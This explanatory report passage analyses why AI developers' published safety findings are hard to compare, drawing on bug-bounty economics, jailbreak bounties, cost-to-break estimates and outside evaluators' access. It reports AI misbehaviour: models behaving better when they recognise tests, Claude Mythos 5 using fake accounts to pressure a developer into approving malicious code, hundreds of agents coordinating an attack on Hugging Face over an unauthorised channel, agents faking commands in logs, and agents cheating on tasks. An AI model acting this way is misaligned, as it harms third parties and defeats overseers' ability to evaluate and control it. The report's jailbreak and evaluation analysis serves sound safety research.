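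### When findings run too low and too high

Published findings are most likely to understate a problem when a bad result would be expensive for the developer and hard for outsiders to discover. Both conditions apply to rare misbehaviour in a company's internal use of its models, incidents buried in old transcripts, and optional tests of models that attract little attention. They probably also apply to biological weapons, where a positive result can trigger costly safeguards and few legitimate customers will pay for the ability itself, although they may pay for the general scientific skill behind it.

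A developer is most likely to overstate a dangerous ability when customers also want that ability and the developer can't or won't publish enough for others to check its findings. Hacking fits both conditions well, especially when most of the flaws a model has found are still unpatched. The risk of overstatement is greater for general claims about what a model or its successor might do than for results on a shared benchmark. A company about to raise money has an extra reason to make such claims.

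A developer can therefore undercount incidents while overstating a model's hacking skill. These incentives also differ between companies. A developer that sells itself as careful and honest gains more from publishing an embarrassing result than one whose customers mainly want a reliable product. Such a developer will publish a larger share of what it finds, so its models will tend to look more dangerous than a quieter rival's, even if both searched equally hard.

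## What do bug bounties teach about faults found with unequal effort?

Software companies faced the problem of uneven searches long before AI developers did, because many of them pay outsiders to look for flaws in their products. In a bug bounty, a company announces which products people may attack and how much it will pay for each kind of flaw. Researchers privately report what they find to the company, which checks the reports, fixes the flaws and usually pays only the first person to report each one. Researchers earn nothing for unsuccessful searches, so how much they search a product depends on whether they think it is worth their time.

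### What determines the number of reports

Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, compared three years of bounties for two web browsers. Google paid about $580,000 in 501 bounties for Chrome, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 in 190 bounties for Firefox. Google's payments averaged about $1,160, with a chance of a much larger reward, while Mozilla paid a fixed amount of about $3,000. By bounty count, Chrome had more than two and a half times as many flaws, but Firefox had far more critical ones, which Finifter and colleagues attribute to a difference in how the two browsers are built.

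The totals also covered only some of each browser's flaws. Bounties accounted for 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. Chrome's programme was more popular, according to a passage quoted in Softpedia's *Bug Bounty Programs Are More Cost Effective than Hiring Full Time Researchers*. Popularity matters because most people who earned a reward from either programme earned only one.

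In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) measured how the number of bugs found varied with the number of researchers in 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for many companies. The number of bugs grew roughly as h^1.10, where h is the number of researchers, so doubling the researchers was associated with slightly more than twice as many bugs. The causation may partly run in reverse, since researchers probably favour programmes where bugs are easy to find.

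One person working longer is a poor substitute for more people. The frequency of researchers reaching a kth bug in the same programme fell as k^−1.85, while their total reward rose only as k^1.40. The expected payoff, which is the product of the two, therefore falls as k^−0.45, and by the tenth bug it is about 35% of its value at the first. Maillart and colleagues think this is because each person's particular skills and habits help them find some bugs quickly but few after that. Researchers do better by moving on to another company's programme.

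Researchers who look for bugs tend to move to new bounty programmes. Discoveries usually peaked within weeks of a programme's launch and then declined as t^−0.4, so a typical programme found about 40% as many bugs in its fortieth week as in its fourth. There were exceptions, such as Twitter, where researchers kept finding bugs at a nearly constant rate. In the simpler versions of the analysis, each new programme launched in a given month was also associated with about 1.2 to 1.4 fewer reports at each existing one. A company's bug count can therefore fall because its software has improved, because its programme has got older or because another company has just launched a bounty.

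The size of the reward seems to have only a small effect on the number of reports. Programmes with higher average bounties received more reports in Maillart's data, but the relationship disappeared when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between programmes. Sridhar and Ng (2021) estimated in *Hacking for good*, using HackerOne's data, that a 1% increase in the reward raises the number of valid reports by only 0.1% to 0.2% at the median. At that rate, doubling the reward would bring in 7% to 15% more reports. Many security researchers apparently care more about reputation, learning or enjoyment than about money.

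Changes in a bug bounty programme still make its results hard to compare over time. In November 2026 OpenAI raised its top reward for flaws in its software to $172,000 including bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). It also planned an AI-powered search for flaws with outside researchers (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*). A rise in reports over the following months won't be evidence that OpenAI's software has got worse.

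### Why vulnerability counts mislead

Public databases combine reports from bounties, companies and independent researchers, and people often use them to decide which of two products is safer. Christey and Martin, who maintained such databases, thought this was usually a mistake. In *Buying Into the Bias* (2013), they traced the problem to four kinds of bias.

Selection bias comes from researchers' choice of what to examine and which flaws to look for. Publication bias comes from their choice of what to make public. Measurement bias covers errors in checking a flaw or rating its severity. A vague report, for example, often gets the worst possible score because nobody can rule that score out. Christey and Martin coined the term "abstraction bias" for differences in what counts as one flaw. One database may group ten related flaws under a single entry while another gives each its own. Anthropic's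 incident count raised the same difficulty because it treated four runs against one company as a single incident.

A few people can produce what looks like a trend. In August 2008 a single researcher with a simple but effective method caused a spike in reports of one type of flaw. From 2012, two researchers greatly increased the count for a single product and became two of the most prolific reporters of flaws. Reports can also drop when one person stops publishing, as a leading researcher of flaws in industrial control systems did to give his new business an advantage. Christey and Martin expected journalists to report on the resulting numbers without mentioning him. An AI developer that hires or loses one very good tester could see a similar change in its findings without any change in its models.

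### The price of the next fault

*Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed measuring security by price instead. It defined a system's cost to break as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a flaw in it. If a company offers $5,000 for a working attack on a rival's product and somebody delivers one, that product's cost to break is at most $5,000, because a criminal could have bought the attack for the same amount. To establish a minimum for its own product, the company can offer a reward for every new flaw and fix each one until the reports stop. It can then argue that breaking the product costs at least as much as the reward.

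A simple model shows why this can give the opposite answer from a bug count. Suppose each attempt to find a flaw costs a researcher c, and has a small chance p of revealing any particular flaw. If N flaws remain, the expected cost of finding one is about

C = c / (N × p)

Suppose an attempt costs $10 and p is one in 100,000. Product A started with 300 flaws, and a busy bounty programme has removed 280. Product B started with 100 flaws, and a quiet programme has removed 20.

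| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported and fixed | 280 | 20 |
| Flaws remaining | 20 | 80 |
| Expected cost of finding the next one | $50,000 | $12,500 |

Product A has 14 times as many reported flaws as B but costs four times as much to break. If both companies offered $20,000 per flaw, researchers who cared only about money would ignore A and search B. They would stop when B had 50 flaws left, because finding another would cost $20,000 on average. B would then have 50 reported flaws, far fewer than A's 280. In real software, people tend to find the easiest flaws first, so the flaws left in A would probably be harder to find than those left in B, and the true gap in cost would be wider.

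A high fixed reward can be an expensive way to learn what it costs to find a flaw, since the company pays the full price even for easy ones. Schechter suggested raising the reward gradually. Maillart and colleagues describe an auction in which the reward starts at R₀ and grows by ε per unit of time, so a flaw reported at time t earns R₀ + εt. The researcher with the lowest costs would like to wait for more money, but can't wait long after the reward becomes attractive to the researcher with the next-lowest costs. The final price therefore approximates what it costs a skilled person to find the next flaw.

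Treating an unclaimed reward as evidence that a product is secure assumes that anyone who could find a flaw for less than the reward will try. Sridhar and Ng's results suggest that many researchers don't respond much to money, so a reward may go unclaimed only because the right people were busy or uninterested. A successful attack is therefore much stronger evidence that a product is insecure than an unclaimed reward is that it is secure. Similarly, a model's success on a test is stronger evidence that it has a capability than its failure is that it lacks one.

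### Bounties on AI safeguards

AI developers have adapted bounties to test the safeguards that stop people from misusing their models. The usual target is a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards on a whole set of forbidden questions. Anthropic describes its programmes in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) and *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. OpenAI describes its own in *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) and a later announcement (2026).

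| Target | Who could enter | Questions | Top reward | Effort reported | Result reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic prototype | Invited testers | 10 | $15,000 | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic public demo, February 2025 | Anyone | 8 | $20,000 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | One universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | Invited testers | – | $25,000 | None found | None found |
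| OpenAI, GPT-5, 2025 | Selected applicants and invited testers | 10 | $25,000 | None found | None found |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, 2026 | Selected applicants | 5 | $25,000, later $50,000 | None found | None found |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6, from July 2026 | Selected applicants | – | $50,000 | None found | None found |

The two Anthropic results are the most informative because the company published the effort behind them. Both tested classifiers, which are separate AI systems that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Nobody defeated the prototype in two months, but it refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. Anthropic then opened a more practical version to the public for a week. Nobody got answers to all eight questions, which concerned chemical weapons, in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal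 and another borderline.

The prototype may not have been the stronger system. If both were equally hard to break, with one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours of work on average, a 3,000-hour search would still find none about 44% of the time (e^(−3000/3700) ≈ 0.44). The test conditions also differed. The public test had fewer questions, and an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, feedback a real attacker wouldn't have. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have responded to attacks as they came in.

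The prize money doesn't measure the cost of the search very well either. Anthropic paid the four successful participants $55,000 in total, or about $15 for each hour worked by all 339 participants combined. If professionals had done the same work at $100 an hour, it would have cost $370,000. But a good specialist might have needed only a small fraction of those hours, and Schechter's measure depends on the cheapest successful attacker rather than the whole crowd.

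OpenAI changed its bounty terms between rounds. The top prize was $25,000 for GPT-5 and initially the same for GPT-5.5, but the GPT-5 round required a single prompt that worked on ten questions, while the GPT-5.5 round required one that worked on five. If a prompt has an 80% chance of working on each question independently, it will work on all five about 33% of the time and on all ten only about 11% of the time. The GPT-5.5 round also covered only the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. A success in one round and a failure in the other would therefore be weak evidence of which model had better safeguards.

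In July 2026 OpenAI turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme. Applicants whom OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. Without knowing how many people took part, how many hours they spent and how many successes they had, outsiders can't tell whether the testers failed or OpenAI kept their successes private.

OpenAI also ended testing of GPT-5.5 on 27 July and left only GPT-5.6 in scope. This change redirected testers to the newer model, whereas software researchers choose when to move to a new programme. If no new jailbreaks for GPT-5.5 were reported after that date, that would not be evidence that its safeguards had held up.

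Public contests that include several companies' models reduce some of these differences. Gray Swan, an AI security company, relaunched its contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for breaking models from leading developers (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Shared rules and prizes make the results easier to compare, provided participants don't spend most of their time on the model they expect to be easiest to break.

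Researchers and developers even disagree about what counts as a finding. When a researcher said he had broken the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from the model and that the others contained only general information already available to the public, as Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek. Anthropic has since published an early draft of a framework, written with its Project Glasswing partners, for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Until developers agree on such a framework, one company may count a partial bypass as a finding while another dismisses it.

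### The hours and dollars it takes to break safeguards

Some testers now report how much effort a jailbreak took, which is closer to Schechter's measure than a count is. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of two leading models released six months apart. Experts needed 10 minutes to defeat the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than 7 hours to defeat the second's, roughly 40 times as long. The institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so a pass-or-fail test would have given both models the same result.

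The exact ratio is uncertain because it comes from one success on each model. If two systems were equally hard to break and successes came at random at a constant rate, one would take at least 40 times as long as the other about 5% of the time. The difference here is probably real, since the first model was broken with an attack that was already public and the second required a new one. But a model that took 7 hours to break would not be clearly stronger than one that took 5.

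Protection also varies widely within a single model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reports that jailbreaking one model took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute later needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI updated the safeguards before release, so the six-hour figure applies to an earlier version. A configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version was better.

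These times are far shorter than the thousands of hours that participants spent on Anthropic's classifiers. The figures aren't directly comparable because the tests covered different systems under different rules, but the testers' skill probably explains part of the gap.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, measures effort in dollars. FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models and estimated what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as a method that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58 to cover every domain tested, or $24 for hacking alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with these attacks would cost more than $14,000. Since every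 model faced the same attacks, unequal testing effort can't explain a gap that large.

The average cost per jailbreak can understate what an attacker would have to spend to find one. If $10,000 of testing produces 200 jailbreaks, the average is $50. But if all 200 are minor variations on one method, finding that method may cost an attacker much more than $50. FAR.AI's technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), therefore also estimates the cost of finding the first jailbreak, since an attacker may need only one.

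Grading errors also affect the price, because missed successes make a model look more expensive to break than it is. When people checked samples of the automatic grader's decisions, they found that it had missed 21 of 85 successful attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The samples from Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contained no successful attacks, so they couldn't be used to estimate how often the grader would miss one on those models.

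FAR.AI warns that its prices apply to a low-effort attacker using its own tools. For some models, an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The prices are still useful for ranking models by their resistance to common attacks, but they don't show what a determined specialist would have to spend.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

Most AI bounties test safeguards, whereas a capability assessment measures what the model could do without them. Safeguards may be weak on a model with little dangerous knowledge and strong on a very capable one. The UK AI Security Institute found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, so ability accounted for about 10% of the variation). It attributes the strength of safeguards mainly to how much effort a company puts into building and testing them. A developer that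 searches hard for jailbreaks may therefore have both more findings and a safer product, like the company behind product A.

That reversal depends on fixing the flaws that the search finds. If the makers of product A had left all 300 flaws in place, the next attacker would have needed only about $3,300 to find one. A developer can often block a jailbreak once it knows about it, but finding that a model can help design a pathogen doesn't remove the ability. The developer can add safeguards, restrict access or try to train the ability away, but these are all less reliable than correcting a line of code. A long list of dangerous capabilities is therefore not a sign of safety the way a long list of repaired bugs can be. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, the developer can't block even jailbreaks. Davies estimates that such models are about 15 times easier to break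 than closed ones.

Money also measures security less well when the attacker isn't after money. Schechter suggested that a system costing $1,000 to break could safely protect $100 from a thief. We can't set a safe price for help with a biological weapon in the same way, because a terrorist doesn't expect to earn the cost back. Attackers can also choose among models, so if several can give the same dangerous help, the public's safety depends on the one that costs least to break, however much the best-protected developer has spent.

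AI agents are also changing the cost of searching for faults. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on Nvidia's older A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, according to its system card, *GPT-5.6*. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million, or 21 times the $50,000 that OpenAI offers outsiders for a universal jailbreak. Counting only human testers and their hours would leave out most of such a search.

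Outsiders have cheaper tools too. In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, had broken into OpenAI with the help of Claude. As agents like Claude improve, the cost of breaking an unchanged system falls. An estimate of that cost from early 2025 may already be far too high, so a comparison of two developers' safeguards should use attacks from the same period and with the same budget.

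## Does testing by the same outside evaluator make results comparable?

An outside evaluator can give every developer's model the same tasks, token budget and grader, and can publish every result. This makes n (the number of probes) and r (the chance of publication) the same for every developer in the formula for the chance of a published finding, r × (1 − (1 − p)^n). But p, the chance that one probe reveals an existing problem, can still differ because it depends on which version of the model the evaluator receives, how well the testers know it, and whether the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

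### Unequal access

Developers largely decide which outside evaluators get access to their models before release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models since 2023. METR wrote 12 of them in partnership with OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which weren't involved. None of the 15 covers a model from Google, Meta or xAI.

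A developer that works with an outside tester can supply versions that the public never sees. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that outside testers had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch. Without the developer's help, a tester usually has only the public version. Models with downloadable weights are a partial exception, because anyone can read their full reasoning and retrain them to stop refusing.

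Testing time before release also varies, even for the same evaluator and developer. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported in 2025 that METR had less time to test o3 than the earlier o1, and that METR expected higher scores with more elicitation. Comparing METR's results would therefore probably understate the improvement from o1 to o3.

The same evaluator does not always run the same tests, either. OpenAI describes its work with outside laboratories as open-ended testing in which each team applies its own methods. Apollo Research, a company that studies deception by AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and compared it with recent OpenAI models and pre-release versions, according to the company's *Scheming research*. Such a test can show whether OpenAI's models are getting more deceptive, but not how they compare with Anthropic's or Google's.

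### Why equal budgets don't mean equal elicitation

Suppose an evaluator gives two models 50 million tokens each. The models may split text into tokens differently, so the same budget can hold more text for one than for the other. A model that reasons at length before every action will also take fewer actions within the budget.

The tools and prompts matter more. Testers usually develop them by running a model, seeing where it fails and fixing the set-up. If they did this with Claude, they will have fixed the problems Claude tends to have, such as misreading a tool's output, but may have missed the problems GPT or Gemini t把 to have. Galea Curmi and Wilde found that a richer scaffold helped some models far more than others, so the choice of set-up can easily affect results more than a modest difference in ability does.

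For example, suppose model A could solve 50% of a set of tasks with the best possible set-up and model B could solve 60%. The testers know A well and reach 95% of its potential, so it scores 47.5%. They reach only 75% of B's potential, so it scores 45%. A scores higher even though B is more capable and both had the same testing budget.

Testers could tune the set-up separately for each model, but they must then decide what counts as equal tuning. If they spend the same number of hours on each, the model they know better still has an advantage. If they keep working until each model's score stops rising, they may spend ten times as long on one as on the other. The second approach is fairer for estimating what each model can do, but few evaluators have that much time before a release.

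### Models that recognise tests

A model that suspects it is in a test may behave better than it would in real use. Let q be the share of test runs in which a model recognises the test, a its rate of misbehaviour when it believes the situation is real, and b its rate when it recognises the test. The evaluator will measure

(1 − q) × a + q × b

Suppose neither model misbehaves when it recognises a test. Model A recognises 90% of tests and misbehaves in 10% of the rest, so it misbehaves in 1% of all tests. Model B recognises 20% and misbehaves in 4% of the rest, so it misbehaves in 3.2% of all tests. If both models treat real use as real, A will misbehave two and a half times as often as B, even though it looked about three times safer in testing. More runs of the same test would only measure these misleading rates more precisely.

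During an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested. But they disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they realised they were in a test. Both explanations fit a low rate of misbehaviour, so the rate can't show which is correct.

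Training may make the problem worse. Cotra, who works at METR, points out that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has only taught its models to do well on alignment benchmarks. If one developer trains on situations that resemble the evaluator's test and another doesn't, the test will favour the first developer's models however they behave outside it.

### What shared tests have found

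In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models. Both relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini with long simulated conversations about difficult or high-stakes situations. VentureBeat reported that o3 came out better aligned than Claude Opus 4, while the other three often looked more worrying than either Claude model tested.

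A reader relying on the companies' own reports would have ranked the models differently. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, so there were no system card findings to count against it, while Anthropic had published a long card for Opus 4.

The exercise wasn't neutral, though. Each company knew its own models best and may have trained them to avoid the faults its tests look for, which would favour those models. It may also have designed its tests around faults it had seen in its own models, which would put them at a disadvantage. When OpenAI tested the models on factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of them but made fewer errors than OpenAI's models, which answered more often. Which company did better depends on how heavily the scoring penalises a refusal compared with a wrong answer. Anthropic said that no single research team could explore every useful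 test design.

The US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025). With a common jailbreak, the most secure of the DeepSeek models complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents based on that DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those based on the American models to follow malicious instructions an attacker had planted in their work. Ho and Berg had found no biology tests from DeepSeek that year, so a reader of developers' own reports might have seen little reason to worry about its models.

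The gap between 94% and 8% is too large for slightly better prompts to explain, but it may not come entirely from the models. A tester can download DeepSeek's weights and run them without any filter, whereas GPT-5 runs on OpenAI's servers, where the company can add filters. CAISI is also part of a department that promotes American industry, so the result would be more convincing if a tester in another country repeated it.

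AISI's hacking tests come closer to a neutral comparison because the institute gives models from different developers the same simulated networks and token limits, and doesn't sell a model of its own. After Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well, The Decoder reported. But Epoch AI's broader comparison put Mythos Preview ahead at writing exploits. Tests by a common evaluator can therefore correct the impression left by a developer's publicity but still rank the models incorrectly.

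Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers far more models. The company writes its own benchmarks, keeps the questions private so developers can't train on them, and publishes results for each model. By December 2026 the tracker had 78 model reports. The table shows three from November.

| Model | Developer | Chance of breaking chemical safeguards, per attempt | Chance of breaking biological safeguards, per attempt | Runs in which the model cheated | Results published |
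|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% | 16 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% | 8 |

The cheating rate is an average over 25 scenarios in which an agent has to complete an ordinary task. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 18.6% of runs. METR's incident catalogue lists three public cases from OpenAI and none from Google, which had suggested the opposite order. The catalogue also covers older models and other kinds of misbehaviour, so the two sources don't strictly contradict each other. But the Gray Swan figures are much better evidence of how often the models cheat, because every model was tested on the same scenarios.

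If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have about a 51% chance of breaking Astra's chemical safeguards and a 95% chance of breaking Neon's. After 200 attempts, the chances would be about 94% for Astra and nearly 100% for Neon. The difference therefore matters a lot for casual misuse and much less for a persistent attacker. These tests measure only safeguards, so they don't show a difference in dangerous knowledge.

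Participants in Gray Swan's public contests don't know which model they are attacking, so unlike in ordinary bounties, they can't target one with a weak reputation. In a contest that ran from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. Success rates by model ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Someone who finds a method that works may still use it repeatedly, which would raise a model's rate without showing that it has more weaknesses. Gray Swan also has a commercial interest, since it sells AI security products, and the tracker has included a version of Nemotron that carries Gray Swan's Cygnet brand.

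GPT-4.1, DeepSeek's models and Google's Gemini models had few or no relevant published findings, yet all did worse on a shared test than models with more such findings. These three cases aren't a random sample, but they are what one would expect if a developer's published findings depend heavily on how much it looks for and discloses.

### METR's pilot with four developers

Shared tests of public models can't show what happens inside the companies, which use their newest models for months before releasing them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that tried to fill this gap. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including its unedited reasoning, and private information about how the company used and monitored its AI agents.

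METR examined whether those agents could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but couldn't make them very hard to shut down. This conclusion covered the companies' agents in general. METR also wrote a private report for each company, but in its public report it tried not to invite "salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety".

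The pilot's rules would have limited a comparison anyway. A company could leave without public notice at any point before it approved the release of its private information, so readers can't tell whether four companies started or five. A company with an alarming result would have had the most reason to leave, so the companies that stayed could look safer as a group than those that started.

METR is unusually frank about the other compromises. Because it needs good relationships with the companies, it objected only to redactions it considered important. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. The companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, and stricter rules might have led fewer companies to take part. But because of the compromises,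 METR didn't tell the public how the four major developers differed, even though it had unusually similar access to them all.

### Six days at OpenAI and eight weeks at Anthropic

The summer's hacking incidents led to two METR investigations on very different terms. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had used an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

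The investigation was originally planned to last two days. On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of an intrusion. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. The investigators substantially expanded and revised their report. Until the third visit, for example, they had thought that a name that appeared throughout the message board referred to a stage of a project, but it belonged to an agent organising much of the work. An investigation that stopped after two days would have given the public a less accurate account of the same models.

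OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. The period it chose, 26 June to 13 July, excluded agents' use of message boards during training since May and attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators agreed not to examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. They couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. OpenAI's own report, which Fortune (2026) says covers events before and after the attack, came out on the same day as theirs. The investigators hadn't seen it in advance, and they weren't tasked with checking its claims.

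The transcripts weren't fully reliable. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 contained commands that the agents had faked. The fakes that Wijk and colleagues noticed were small tests, but the researchers couldn't rule out subtler ones. Transcripts often ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents with worse judgement than human researchers.

Anthropic agreed to an initial eight weeks with METR to investigate its own incidents in Irregular's tests. That is about 40 working days, nearly seven times as many as METR's staff spent at OpenAI. The ratio is an unreliable measure of effort, because the OpenAI figure counts days on site while the Anthropic figure is the length of an agreement, and the number of investigators may differ. But Anthropic's incidents involved only seven runs, compared with hundreds of agents at OpenAI, so METR can examine each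 run far more closely.

An investigation can raise a company's incident count before the investigators have read anything. Anthropic found its fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR. Neither METR investigation covers the incidents at Google and Meta. If METR finds something new at Anthropic, that will be a reason to look harder at the other companies, not to think Anthropic's models are worse.

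### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what the six publish but can require narrow redactions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

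OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research, and the AI research organisations Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

METR now works inside both companies. Even so, its position has varied from one assignment to the next.

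| METR's work in 2026 | Developers | What METR could see | What the developer could do to the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot on rogue deployments | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Best internal models and private information | Leave silently; redact its own private information |
| Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI | About 1,300 transcripts and nine researchers | Redact non-public information |
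| Review of misalignment risks | Anthropic | One internal report | Veto it or redact any part |
| Assessment of AI research speed | Anthropic | Private risk report and extensive internal data | Redact non-public information |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Access like an employee's | Require narrow redactions |

A developer's right to redact an outside review can matter more than its right to block it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says that Anthropic could have blocked the review but removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, so readers at least know how much of the argument they can't check.

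That assessment estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In August Anthropic had told the public that the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR used figures from the private version of the same report to calculate a factor of 1.97 for one leading indicator. "Less than two" and "about two" both describe 1.97 accurately, but they leave readers with different impressions. METR eventually judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

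A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic to justify the redactions. White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the redacted information could help other developers move faster. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The explanation is reasonable, but Anthropic also has the most to gain from keeping the evidence private.

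The assessment covers only Anthropic. Someone comparing developers would see an outside estimate of rapid acceleration at Anthropic and might conclude that it was the company closest to losing control of its research. But another company could be accelerating just as fast without having let anyone measure it.

### Whether to rely on outside evaluators

Outside evaluators have been willing to disagree with a company that gives them access. METR (2026) concluded in May that part of Anthropic's February risk report didn't support its own conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Few outsiders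 could have made that judgement from the public report alone.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. The risk of losing access is the most serious problem for comparisons, because a company that expects a bad result can stop cooperating. METR doesn't accept payment from developers, which removes one conflict of interest, but it still depends on them for access and free computing credits.

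Paid evaluators could have the money to do far more testing than a nonprofit can. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI. Anthropic also concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, so two developers could each announce an embedded team and receive very different levels of scrutiny.

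Cotra says evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge the work without relying on the evaluator's reputation. When her own team investigated OpenAI, it explained its methods but didn't release its prompts or code. OpenAI also allowed the team to quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning, although the private report contained more than 100. Outsiders can therefore follow the argument but can't repeat the analysis. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

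When developers all rely on a single evaluator, a flaw in its test would distort every score at once. Irregular's mistake affected four developers because all four had hired the company. The ranking might survive if the flaw affected all models equally, but the points above about prompts and test recognition are good reasons to expect that the effects would differ between models.

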